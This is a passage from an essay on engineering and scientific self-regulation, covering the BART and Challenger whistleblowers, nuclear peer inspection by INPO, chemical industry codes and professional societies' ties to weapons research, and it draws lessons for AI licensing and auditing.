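The engineers sued, and in January 1975 IEEE submitted a brief to the court, although it was not a party to the case. IEEE argued that an engineer's contract of employment includes an implied duty to protect the public, so an employer breaks the contract by dismissing an engineer for doing so. The court never ruled on this argument because the three engineers soon settled, reportedly for $75,000 between them. They had at first denied to their managers that they were behind the complaints, and this denial would have hurt their case at trial. In 1978 an IEEE committee gave them an award for service in the public interest.

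IEEE's brief came almost three years after the dismissals, and by then the engineers had spent months out of work. It may have made other employers more careful, but it did not get anyone's job back or fix the trains. IEEE later set up an ethics hotline, and one of its advisers tells his story in ETHW's *Challenges IEEE Faced Supporting Ethical Behavior and Professionalism*. But Elden, in *IEEE's Engineers and Technologists Need Their Own Professional Society*, complains that IEEE's board refused to provide the ethics advice and support that its own by-laws had approved, and he blames the influence of business. His account is partisan, but the conflict of interest is real, because a society that admits managers as well as engineers may include the people an engineer accuses.

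### The night before the Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber rings sealed the joints between the rockets' segments, and he worried that cold weather would make them too stiff to hold back the hot gas. In July 1985 he warned his managers in writing that a failure could kill the crew.

On 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast at the launch site, he and his colleagues recommended that NASA not launch Challenger below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the rings on the coldest previous flight. NASA officials objected. Thiokol's managers then conferred among themselves, and one told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers approved the launch over the engineers' objections. The next morning the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight,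 killing all seven people on board.

Boisjoly described the meeting to a presidential commission. His company, Thiokol, sidelined him, some colleagues shunned him, and he stopped working there within months. An American scientific association gave him an award for his honesty in 1988. Thiokol demoted Allan McDonald, another engineer who had opposed the launch and testified about it, but gave him a better job, redesigning the joint, after members of Congress threatened its NASA contracts. Congress could protect McDonald because, unlike any engineering society, it had power over NASA, Thiokol's largest customer.

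On the night of 27 January, the engineers needed the authority to stop the launch. They had already told the managers exactly what might go wrong, and a legal brief could not have helped because the decision took only a few hours. If the law had required a licensed engineer to seal the approval, the vice-president might still have given in, but he would have been risking his own career. If he had refused, Thiokol would have had to find another qualified engineer to sign overnight.

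### Voluntary codes for AI

AI developers have many sets of ethical principles to choose from. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena counted 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in 2019. The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a 2017 meeting at the conference centre the biologists had used in 1975. Under these principles, teams were to cooperate so that nobody would cut corners on safety. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI signed them, but their companies went on to compete fiercely.

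The ACM's 2018 code has stricter wording. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them frequently, "or it should not be deployed". A developer who took that literally might refuse to release many frontier models. But the code does not specify how reliable a prediction has to be, and no ACM official inspects a model before release. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) reports that such codes often lack guidance people can act on, which makes it easy for companies to use ethical language to deflect criticism.

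### A licence to build AI

Sharma wants Congress to replace voluntary principles with a licence. A federal board would decide what counts as AI engineering, set technical and ethical standards, and discipline people who broke them. Only licensed engineers could build commercial AI products. Whoever gave final approval would be responsible for the whole product, from the training data to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. People harmed by a product could sue the engineers for malpractice, and employers would probably pay for insurance, as hospitals do for doctors.

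She gives an example that comes close to a guild's power to set limits. If the profession decided that making the most capable models available for anyone to download was against the public interest, it could prohibit its members from releasing them. Meta could not then order its engineers to release such a model, because they would be committing malpractice.

Her best evidence concerns ordinary products, the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out to help doctors during the COVID-19 pandemic. One review she cites examined 62 models for diagnosing the disease from scans and found none fit for clinical use, often because of basic errors. A board could have prevented many of those errors by teaching and enforcing sound methods.

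The proposal fits frontier AI less well. Courts would judge engineers by customary care, meaning what competent members of the profession usually do. That protects a careful engineer from an ignorant jury, but if every laboratory races, racing would meet the standard. Sharma would also exempt research laboratories, on the grounds that they do not build for the public. Training a model for a commercial product would need a licence, but a company might describe its most dangerous experiments as research, and those could do harm before there was any product to seal. She also hopes that engineers with a portable licence would leave large companies to start their own. This might help customers, but it would also increase the number of developers who have to agree before anyone can slow down.

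NSPE similarly says that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as professional engineers. It has an interest in this, since licensing AI engineers would enlarge the profession it represents. But it also understands that the industrial exemption made the Texas software licence irrelevant. An AI licence with the same exemption would cover freelance consultants but not the staff of any frontier laboratory.

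### Standards, borders and entry barriers

Critics of the idea say AI has no settled standards for a board to enforce. Sharma replies that doctors and lawyers also rely on judgement, and that a board can begin by forbidding the worst practices. She admits that existing AI standards are thin compared with the manual psychiatrists use for diagnosis. One version of that manual took thousands of experts six years to prepare, and AI methods would change a great deal in that time.

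The ACM's 1999 objection to licensing still applies to the most capable AI systems. A board could test whether midwives knew how to prevent infections, but nobody yet knows how to make a very powerful model safe, so a licence for engineers might reassure the public without good reason. A board could still require tests, records and incident reports, or forbid some kinds of work, because none of this involves certifying that a model is safe.

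Enforcing licences across borders is a harder problem. Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, saw the appeal of Sharma's idea but doubted that it was feasible, and one of his readers pointed out that anyone can download a model built abroad. The authorities where a bridge is built can refuse to approve it. A country could similarly require a licensed engineer's seal on any AI product sold to its residents, but it could not control what a foreign laboratory trained or used internally. Even friendly neighbouring countries take years to recognise each other's licences. Engineers from the United States, Canada and Mexico began talks in 1992 and signed an agreement in 1995. Seven years later, a supporter of the Texas scheme believed that no other state had adopted the rule Texas made to implement the agreement.

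Economists dislike licensing because it limits the number of people who can do a job. The same limit would also make refusal more effective, because an employer would have fewer people to replace those who refused.

The same shortage lets a profession raise its own pay, and boards run by practitioners have often been tempted to use it that way. In 1981 Texas allowed its engineering board to restrict competitive bidding, three years after the US Supreme Court had struck down NSPE's ban on it. Sharma proposes that at least half of an AI board's members should not be practising AI engineers, and that a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, should enforce the standards. She would also give the board a generous budget, noting that state medical boards are so short of staff and money that they tolerate poor care.

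## Nuclear operators inspecting one another

Licensing boards discipline engineers mostly after something has gone wrong. Since the early 1980s, American nuclear operators have tried to find problems sooner through peer inspection, in which staff from several companies examine the safety of another company's plant. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which runs the inspections, is an industry association whose members are the companies that run the plants, not the engineers who work in them. Engineers do much of the inspecting, but chief executives dominate INPO's board.

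### Why the utilities founded INPO

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, but federal regulators temporarily closed other companies' reactors of the same make and licensed no new reactors for months.

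The same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio. The operators there closed it in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

In October 1979 a commission appointed by President Carter told the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter federal regulation. The utilities created INPO two months later. The political scientist Rees wrote the main study of what followed, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). He sorted the commission's main recommendations into four themes, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*: involvement by managers, shared norms, learning from experience, and professionalism, none of which is mainly about equipment.

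The book's title describes the companies' position, in which each could lose its business because of an accident at another's plant. This gave them a common interest in safety but also a temptation to free ride. Suppose there are 50 companies, and an accident at any one would cost every company $1 billion. One company could spend $30 million to remove a 1 per cent chance of an accident at its own plant. That would save it $10 million on average, so it would not spend the money if it considered only itself. But it would save the group $500 million on average, so the other 49 have good reason to press it to spend the money.

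### Visits, grades and a private room

INPO inspects each plant about every two years. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry, described the process as it stood in 2010. A team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up and reviewing its findings. It also watched control-room crews deal with simulated emergencies.

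INPO then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5, and disclosed the grade only to the utilities' chief executives and the site's managers. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives privately and told them every site's grade. Anyone whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At dinner, before a larger audience, INPO praised only the plants graded 1. An executive told Claims Journal (2010) that when INPO's CEO calls, "you call him back immediately."

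INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only because the reports stay private. But this secrecy also keeps the public from knowing which plants did badly. A campaign group asked the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for the INPO reports in its files, and an appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could keep them secret.

INPO also collects accounts of incidents, removes the plant's name and circulates the lessons, so that a crew in Pennsylvania should now hear about a stuck valve in Ohio. Since 1985 INPO has run a national training academy, whose accrediting board can put a plant's training programme on probation. The NRC, which licenses individual reactor operators, relied on this voluntary scheme for training until a court ruled in 1990 that the law required binding rules.

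INPO can suspend a member but had never done so by 2007. Much of its power comes from two other organisations. The first is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' mutual insurer, which covers damage to their plants. It charges sites with good INPO grades less and expects a company that leaves INPO to arrange equally good oversight. The second is the NRC, which can close a plant. If INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out.

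INPO also avoids one common cause of capture because it does not lobby for nuclear power. The American Petroleum Institute, by contrast, both writes safety standards and lobbies for the oil industry. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every company could easily meet.

INPO has 22 member companies, about 375 staff and a budget of roughly $110 million, according to its own chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. It expected its members to lend it another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

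### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

Philadelphia Electric ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Outsiders know how INPO dealt with it because Austin, the company's president, sent the NRC a confidential letter in which Zack Pate, INPO's president, set out the history (Austin, 1988).

| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Finds declining performance and tells the chief executive | – |
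| December 1985 to January 1986 | Visits early, gives the plant a 5 and calls its standards "unacceptably low" | – |
| June 1986 | – | Criticises management and asks the chief executive to come to Washington |
| October to November 1986 | Raises the grade to 4 | Chairman meets the chief executive privately |
| 31 March 1987 | – | Orders the plant to shut down |
| August 1987 | Tells a committee of the company's directors that its basic approach has not changed | Raises many questions about the recovery plan |
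| September 1987 | Visits again and gives the plant a 5 | Rejects the company's claim that the problems lay mainly at the plant |
| January 1988 | Tells the directors that senior managers have escaped responsibility | – |

Late in 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control-room crews more professional. The engineers complained to managers that operators were sleeping on duty, without success, and then went to the NRC. According to NRC (1988) testimony, the sleeping was widespread, and supervisors and managers knew about it. The NRC closed the plant because, according to its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the agency no longer had "reasonable assurance" of safe operation.

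INPO had trouble finding out how bad things had been. The company at first refused to let INPO read the notes of an internal investigation, and agreed in December 1987 only after Pate insisted. People interviewed for the investigation described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everybody there was asleep.

On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to the directors that the crews' behaviour was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He added that the company had punished the operators and the plant manager but apparently nobody at headquarters. He asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. Austin forwarded it on 29 January, saying it raised no new substantive issues. He resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. The NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO)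 Nuclear Management Update* (1988) reported that in March the company named a new president and a new head of nuclear operations, and announced that its chairman, James Everett, would retire in April. The NRC later proposed a fine of $1.25 million, the largest in its history, and smaller fines for 33 operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*.

In his chronology, Pate attributes the shutdown order to the reports of sleeping operators, although the oil spill commission thought INPO's concerns had prompted it. Peach Bottom received a grade of 5 after the December 1985 visit and was still running in March 1987. The commission says that a 5 triggers a shutdown, which may have become the practice later.

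INPO had more influence on what happened after the closure. By January 1988 the shutdown had reportedly cost the company $58 million, and the NRC would not let the plant reopen until it was satisfied with the management. Pate, a respected figure from the directors' own industry, could tell them that the fault lay at headquarters. If the plant had still been earning money, they might have ignored him, as the chief executive largely had for three years.

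### Fewer emergency shutdowns

Reactors shut down automatically when instruments detect something abnormal, an event called a scram. In the early 1980s a typical American plant had six automatic scrams a year, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). By 2007 most plants had none. The typical plant's output had risen from 63 per cent of the maximum possible to more than 91 per cent, and workers' collective radiation dose had fallen to about a seventh of its earlier level.

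Although these are INPO's figures, companies must report scrams to the NRC, so they would find it hard to hide many. It is harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required better control rooms, emergency procedures and training. Many reactors were new in the early 1980s and still had faults that their owners later fixed. Owners also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, because a large reactor loses roughly $1 million in sales for each day it stands idle. Scrams became rarer in other countries too.

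Rees, who drew on well over 100 interviews, credits INPO with a large part of the change. His interviews are good evidence that managers took INPO seriously, but the people he spoke to could not know what the NRC would have achieved alone. Every American operator joined INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with. INPO probably contributed most by spreading lessons quickly and pressing the worst-run companies to do more than the law required.

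The lack of meltdowns is weaker evidence than the fall in scrams. Large American power reactors had run for very roughly 450 reactor-years before the accident at Three Mile Island, and have run for about 4,500 since. Even if the risk had never changed, a single meltdown would have had about a 1 in 11 chance of falling in the earlier period. The utilities also founded INPO because of that accident, so almost any comparison of before and after would make INPO look more effective than it was.

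INPO says in its 2026 chapter for the NRC report that scrams rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. It also says that its plan to halve the number of serious failures from the 2021 level is "proving to be challenging".

### What inspectors missed at Davis-Besse and Fukushima

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the reactor vessel's lid, which was about 15 centimetres thick. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the highly pressurised water. The corrosion had gone on for years, during which INPO's teams and federal inspectors had both visited and the plant had scored well on the NRC's public indicators. Its owner had also persuaded the NRC to let it postpone an inspection of the lid by several weeks. The plant stayed closed for two years.

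Since INPO keeps its grades secret, the public cannot check whether it had warned Davis-Besse's owner. Afterwards INPO told every plant to discuss the case with managers, assess its own attitude to safety and investigate any condition that staff could not readily explain. In 2003 it began separate visits to look for this kind of leak. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that the NRC put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its top category for 2025. But Davis-Besse shows that a reactor can get good marks while a serious fault is growing.

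The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded in 1989 after Chernobyl, carries out similar peer reviews in other countries. INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre, one of four worldwide. Before 2011 WANO had less power than INPO because, outside North America, its reviews were less frequent and generally did not affect a company's insurance, and it could not count on a strong national regulator to act if a member ignored it.

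WANO's reviewers also concentrated on how well staff operated a plant, not on whether its design suited the site. In 2008 engineers at Tokyo Electric Power calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach its Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose defences were designed for waves of about 6 metres, but the company did not raise them. In March 2011 a wave of roughly 14 metres flooded the plant's emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. Visiting operators checking how the crew worked would have had little reason to question the height of the sea wall. WANO's members later agreed to more frequent reviews that also covered emergency planning and aspects of design.

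### Responsible Care

As with nuclear operators, an accident at one chemical company could damage the reputation of all the others. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and polls showed that most Americans blamed the industry as a whole for such failures. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, made a programme called Responsible Care compulsory for its members.

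The programme had more than 100 recommended practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to reduce waste, for example, but could decide by how much, and could in principle comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". No outsider had to check the reports, and the association had not expelled anyone for failing to comply.

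In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked, using the emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members of the programme in 1990 and 160 were by 1996. The members were mostly large and owned about a third of the facilities.

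Some chemicals are much more poisonous than others, so King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, counting a pound of arsenic as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a factory of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and measured how far each factory's emissions were above or below that level.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join Responsible Care. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. This second result is less certain, because the gap was no longer distinguishable from zero when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. But that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members. The study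 found no sign that the programme made members cleaner, though it does not prove that it made any of them worse.

Emissions across the industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same years. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), which also quotes the industry's reply. If the association had published only its own members' emissions, the programme would have looked like a success. This is another reason to be careful with INPO's figures, because nobody can compare them with figures for non-members.

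*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists the ways self-regulation fails. Bad companies can join to improve their image, members can neglect their duties when nobody checks, and outsiders can free ride on the industry's better reputation. INPO's inspections, grades and link to insurance address all three to some degree. King and Lenox also point out that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, and that it had the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its codes and required outside verification of a new security programme.

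### The Frontier Model Forum and a proposed clearinghouse

AI developers have an industry association too. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes guidance on testing models and writing safety plans, and helps fund outside research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, so the forum does some of what INPO does with incident reports. But it does not send staff from one laboratory to inspect another, grade its members' safety or punish those that do badly.

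Peer inspection would be harder to arrange in AI. Most American utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly and could charge customers for safety improvements, so they had little to fear from a visit by another utility's engineers. An inspector from a rival AI laboratory might learn a training method worth billions of dollars. Competition law also limits the penalties that rival firms can agree on. AI developers have no equivalent of the utilities' mutual insurer, and no American agency can close a frontier laboratory as readily as the NRC closed Peach Bottom.

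The Federation of American Scientists, which grew out of the atomic scientists' campaign of 1945, has suggested using independent auditors instead. Its paper *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI still rest on tests by the developer or by a firm the developer has chosen. The paper proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditing firms, pay for audits from industry fees and decide which firm audits which developer. An auditor could then write a harsh report without worrying that the developer would hire someone else next time, and developers would not have to show their secrets to a competitor's staff.

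This resembles the "informed outsiders" whom King and Lenox thought self-regulation might need. But the fee scheme would be voluntary, so the developer with the most to hide might stay out. INPO avoided this problem because a utility that left would have risked losing its insurance. Congress could create a similar incentive, for example by buying AI only from developers that accept audits.

The proposal also says that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and gives this as one reason for using private auditors under federal oversight. If that is right, an AI auditor may have a weaker regulator behind it than INPO had in 1987. The auditor would also need a way for a laboratory's own staff to report problems safely. At Peach Bottom, INPO's visiting experts noticed poor supervision, but the reports that operators were asleep came from engineers who worked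 the same shifts.

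## Professional bodies that defended the technology

American nuclear operators policed one another because an accident at any plant could have damaged them all. Members of some other professions had more to lose from restraint. In the 1920s the American Chemical Society lobbied against a treaty banning chemical weapons in war. From 1955 a committee of the American Society for Microbiology advised the army's biological weapons laboratory. In 2005 the American Psychological Association approved of psychologists helping with military interrogations.

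A professional body is captured when it serves the industry or agency it was meant to restrain. The term fits the psychologists' association best, because the association wrote the ethical rules for its members' work. The other two societies were not founded to restrain weapons, and their officers could defend weapons research simply by looking after their members.

### Chemists against the Geneva Protocol

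In June 1925 the United States signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. Countries could still make and store them, and the protocol provided for no inspectors or penalties. The Senate had approved a similar ban on gas by 72 votes to 0 in 1922, so President Coolidge's officials expected it to approve this one with little trouble.

On 3 August 1925 the council of the American Chemical Society (ACS) publicly opposed the Geneva Protocol. The society's leaders argued that gas was more humane than explosives, that countries would use any effective weapon regardless of what they had signed, and that ratification would hinder research for national defence.

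British army figures seemed to support the first argument, since only about 3 per cent of gas casualties had died, against 40 per cent of other casualties. But the figures covered only soldiers, many of whom had gas masks, and left out lasting illness. Armies had also used gas alongside shells, not instead of them. The argument about research was legally weak, because the protocol did not restrict research. It made more sense as a worry about budgets, since Congress might not pay much for a weapon the country had promised not to use.

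The army's Chemical Warfare Service had the most to fear from such cuts. At least 500 ACS members had served in it during the First World War, and the society had already lobbied for it. Dye manufacturers also had an interest, because their factories could switch to making poison gas, which gave them a patriotic argument for tariffs on German dyes. The American Legion and other veterans' groups joined the campaign. The ACS lobbied every senator, and a former ACS president urged Coolidge to drop the protocol. In December 1926, after a short debate, the administration withdrew it without a vote.

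NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, blames lobbying by the Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry, and does not single out the ACS. The government also made the mistake of giving opponents time to organise. In 1922 the Senate had voted within seven weeks of the signing, but this time opponents had almost 18 months. The society probably could not have stopped the protocol alone, but it gave senators a scientific reason to side with an army branch that was protecting its own budget.

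The United States did not ratify the protocol until January 1975. The delay made little difference in the Second World War, when President Roosevelt promised not to use gas first. It mattered more in Vietnam, where American forces used tear gas and herbicides.

The ACS reversed its position in September 1970, after President Nixon had said he would ask the Senate to ratify the treaty. In 1973 it also opposed his exemption for tear gas and herbicides. Price (1974), a former ACS president, urged a senator to support ratification without that exemption, and enclosed a letter from the society to President Ford. In that letter, the society credited much of the later work to a public affairs committee it had set up in 1965. About 60 per cent of the members still worked in industry, so their jobs had not permanently determined the society's position. But the society took 45 years to change it, and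 did so only when a president already supported ratification. Ford kept Nixon's view that the treaty did not cover tear gas and herbicides, though he renounced their first use in most circumstances.

### Microbiologists and Fort Detrick

The ACS also advised the army's chemists through a committee, and microbiologists copied the idea. *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War* (Vogel, 2021) describes how their society set up a committee in 1955 to advise on research at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where the army developed biological weapons. Its members needed security clearances, so a president of the society might appoint people whose work he was not allowed to know about. The laboratory had a say in who advised it, because the president consulted Detrick's technical director when a place fell vacant, according to a reply from the society's secretary printed in a branch newsletter of October 1967.

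By Vogel's count, half of the society's presidents between 1930 and 1970 had some connection with biological weapons research. In 1966 Riley Housewright was both president of the society, by then called the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), and scientific director of Fort Detrick.

The committee met only once or twice a year, so its scientific advice was limited. Its approval was more valuable, because Detrick's managers could cite it in arguments over money and status. The society's leaders discouraged public discussion of whether such research was right. Many of the society's members had not heard of the committee until the journalist Elinor Langer mentioned it in *Science* in January 1967.

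Alvin Clark, a Berkeley scientist who led the Northern California branch, then invited Housewright to a discussion. Housewright privately told a colleague that he saw no purpose in sending a "sacrificial goat". The branch held a debate without him that November. In January 1968 the branch's officers, including Clark and Heckley, mailed members a resolution to vote on, with an unmarked inner envelope to keep each vote secret.

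Nationally, the dispute took more than a year to settle:

| Date | Who voted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1967 | Members at the annual meeting | Keep the committee, by roughly 300 to 30 |
| November 1967 | The committee itself | Recommend its own dissolution, unanimously |
| May 1968 | The society's leaders | Accept the recommendation |
| May 1968 | The annual business meeting | Recommend bringing the committee back, by 172 to 58 |
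| Summer 1968 | The wider council, by post | Confirm the dissolution |

The committee's members had voted to dissolve it for different reasons. Its chairman thought the society should not have a standing committee for any government agency, while others complained that it no longer reached anyone senior enough in the army. Agreement on dissolving it broke down when the society's new president, Salvador Luria, who opposed biological weapons, publicly praised the decision as an ethical stand. One member protested at the business meeting, "Many here had had their careers furthered by Fort Detrick".

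Before the postal vote, Luria said he had expressed only a personal view. His allies argued that Detrick's work was none of the society's business, so the society should neither endorse nor condemn it. They won by avoiding the question of whether anyone should make biological weapons.

Detrick lost an endorsement when the committee ended, but its research continued. *ASM and Biological Arms Control* (2016) reports that the controversy eased in 1970, when the society's council adopted a statement that included a commitment to non-secrecy. Only three later presidents on Vogel's list had ties to biological weapons research. That is weak evidence that the safeguard worked, because the United States had by then given up the weapons and no longer needed the society's help to develop them.

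### Meselson's campaign

Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons since the 1960s, did not belong to the ASM. He had learned about the weapons in 1963 as a consultant to the US government's arms control agency. An officer at Fort Detrick told him they were much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that a country with a large nuclear arsenal had nothing to gain from showing others a cheap way to kill on the same scale.

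In February 1967 he and three colleagues took a letter to the White House. Its signatories included 17 Nobel Prize winners and 129 members of the National Academy of Sciences, Kramer reported in *Over 5000 Scientists Ask President To Ban Chemical-Biological Warfare*. They asked President Johnson to stop using chemical weapons in Vietnam and to declare that the United States would not be the first to use biological ones, but Johnson did neither.

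Meselson had a better opportunity in 1969, when Henry Kissinger, whom he knew from Harvard, became Nixon's national security adviser. Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018) reports that he wrote papers for Kissinger. The New York Times may have exaggerated their friendship. When it called them close friends and neighbours, Meselson (1969) told Kissinger that he would be glad if it were true but did not even know where Kissinger had lived. That August Slater (1969), the president of the Salk Institute, also wrote to Kissinger, about a meeting of 29 scientists, lawyers and disarmament specialists.

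In November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and ended research on using them offensively. He left open whether this covered toxins, which are poisons that living things make. Officials considered keeping all toxins, keeping only those that chemists could synthesise, or giving them all up. In February 1970 Nixon gave them all up, and Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits Meselson alone for this decision.

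Meselson's influence is more plausible on toxins, a narrow question that officials had not settled, than on the larger decision. Vogel points to an internal review that found biological weapons caused political embarrassment for little military gain. The Secretary of Defense also wanted to end the programme, and nuclear weapons already deterred attacks. At the Harvard celebration, the former defence secretary Ashton Carter said Meselson was more responsible than anyone else for the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, though praise on such occasions tends to be generous. Meselson does seem to have given the White House good arguments when it was ready to use them.

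### Psychologists and interrogation

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government authorised interrogators to use methods such as sleep deprivation and painful positions on prisoners held abroad. The CIA also used waterboarding, which simulates drowning. Some psychologists helped to design or monitor interrogations. Their advice could help interrogators defend themselves legally, because in 2002 Justice Department lawyers told the CIA that interrogators could consult experts to show they had not intended severe mental pain.

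In June 2005, after newspapers and the Red Cross had reported abuse of prisoners, a task force of the American Psychological Association (APA) met for three days and concluded that psychologists could ethically assist interrogations. Six of its nine voting members worked for the military or intelligence agencies. The APA's ethics director wrote most of the report during the meeting, and the board adopted it less than a week later in an emergency session. Supporters argued that a psychologist could notice when an interrogator was becoming abusive and step in. But a psychologist can protect prisoners this way only with clear limits to enforce and the authority to enforce them.

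In 2006 the American Psychiatric Association, which represents medical doctors, told its members not to take part directly in interrogations. The Pentagon then said it would try to use psychologists instead, whose professional rules allowed them to take part.

Critics suspected that the APA had worked with the government, and in November 2014 the APA's board hired a law firm to investigate. The lawyers published the 542-page *Independent Review Report to APA* (2015) in July, and Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015) issued a corrected version, *Independent Review Report*, in September. The lawyers concluded that APA officials had secretly coordinated with Defense Department officials to keep the guidelines loose, mainly to please the department. The department employed many psychologists, paid for research and had trained some psychologists to prescribe drugs, a right the APA wanted for the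 profession. A senior APA official who influenced the process was married to a military psychologist who had worked at Guantánamo Bay.

Sutton (2015), in *Torture report 'will help define the meaning of psychology'*, highlights two other findings, that APA officials had deliberately ignored abuse and that they had improperly handled ethics complaints against prominent national security psychologists. Physicians for Human Rights' *Preliminary Statement on the Hoffman Report* took the findings as proof that the APA had helped to shield a torture programme. Hoffman's team described the motive more narrowly. Social Science Space (2015) reported that they thought the officials wanted to "curry favor" with the department, which may have enabled abuse.

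The people they criticised disputed this, and several sued for defamation in 2017. The Society for Military Psychology, a division of the APA, describes in its *Hoffman Report* how it set up its own task force to respond. Military psychologists argued that the Defense Department had already banned abusive methods by 2005, so guidelines that matched its policy could not have been meant to permit abuse. If so, the guidelines may have done less harm to prisoners than critics feared, but a profession that copies its ethics from an employer has no separate standard to apply if the employer's rules get worse.

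The investigators could not compel anyone to testify, had no security clearances, and acknowledged that some witnesses had refused to meet them. Their evidence of coordination is stronger than their evidence about motives, because they had more than 50,000 documents and did not have to rely on memories of events ten years earlier.

The American Psychological Association (APA) apologised and senior leaders left, according to its *APA Announces Retirements and Resignation of Senior Leaders*. Members had already voted in 2008 to keep psychologists out of detention sites that broke international law, unless they worked for the prisoners or for an independent human rights group. In August 2015 the APA's council went further and voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations. APA Division 16's *COR action regarding interrogations* (2015) explains that United Nations bodies,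 not the US government, would decide which sites broke international law. The APA also promised clearer rules on conflicts of interest.

The ban was not part of the ethics code, so the APA could not discipline anyone for breaking it. Even so, within months the ban led the military to withdraw psychologists from many of their roles with prisoners at Guantánamo. The military evidently wanted its psychologists to stay in good standing with their profession. But it was giving up much less than it would have in 2005, because President Obama had banned the harshest methods in 2009.

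### Money, jobs and pride

Ties between colleagues, as well as government money, help explain why these bodies acted as they did. Elected officers will struggle to condemn what a large group of their members does for a living. Many microbiologists who defended the Detrick committee had no army contract, but they had friends, former students and fellow members who worked at Detrick. In 1952 one member said the society had to accept Detrick's staff "unless the Society is prepared to anathematize all of these people". Even after Nixon ended the weapons programme, the ASM lobbied over how the government treated the laboratory's redundant staff.

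Nobody needed to plant presidents with government ties, because societies usually elect eminent people and the government had recruited many eminent microbiologists for weapons research during the Second World War. Microbiologists were also anxious about their profession's status and envied that of chemists, so an official advisory role flattered them. Years later Housewright was still complaining that Meselson was "not a microbiologist".

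Rules on conflicts of interest are most useful against secret coordination like that which Hoffman's team found at the APA, where a few officials had misled everyone else. These rules would have done little at the ACS or the ASM, where members with no personal conflict openly voted the same way as those who had one. The ASM changed partly because its membership grew from about 2,000 in 1943 to 12,000 in 1968, and many of the newcomers had no connection with wartime weapons research.

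### Access and dependence

Some microbiologists at the 1967 debate in California defended the Detrick committee as the ASM's best chance to influence policy on biological weapons. Their argument is serious, because Britain's Atomic Scientists' Association stayed neutral and had little influence, and Meselson's 5,000 signatures did not persuade Johnson. To influence policy, Meselson needed a consultant's knowledge of the weapons and a contact in the White House.

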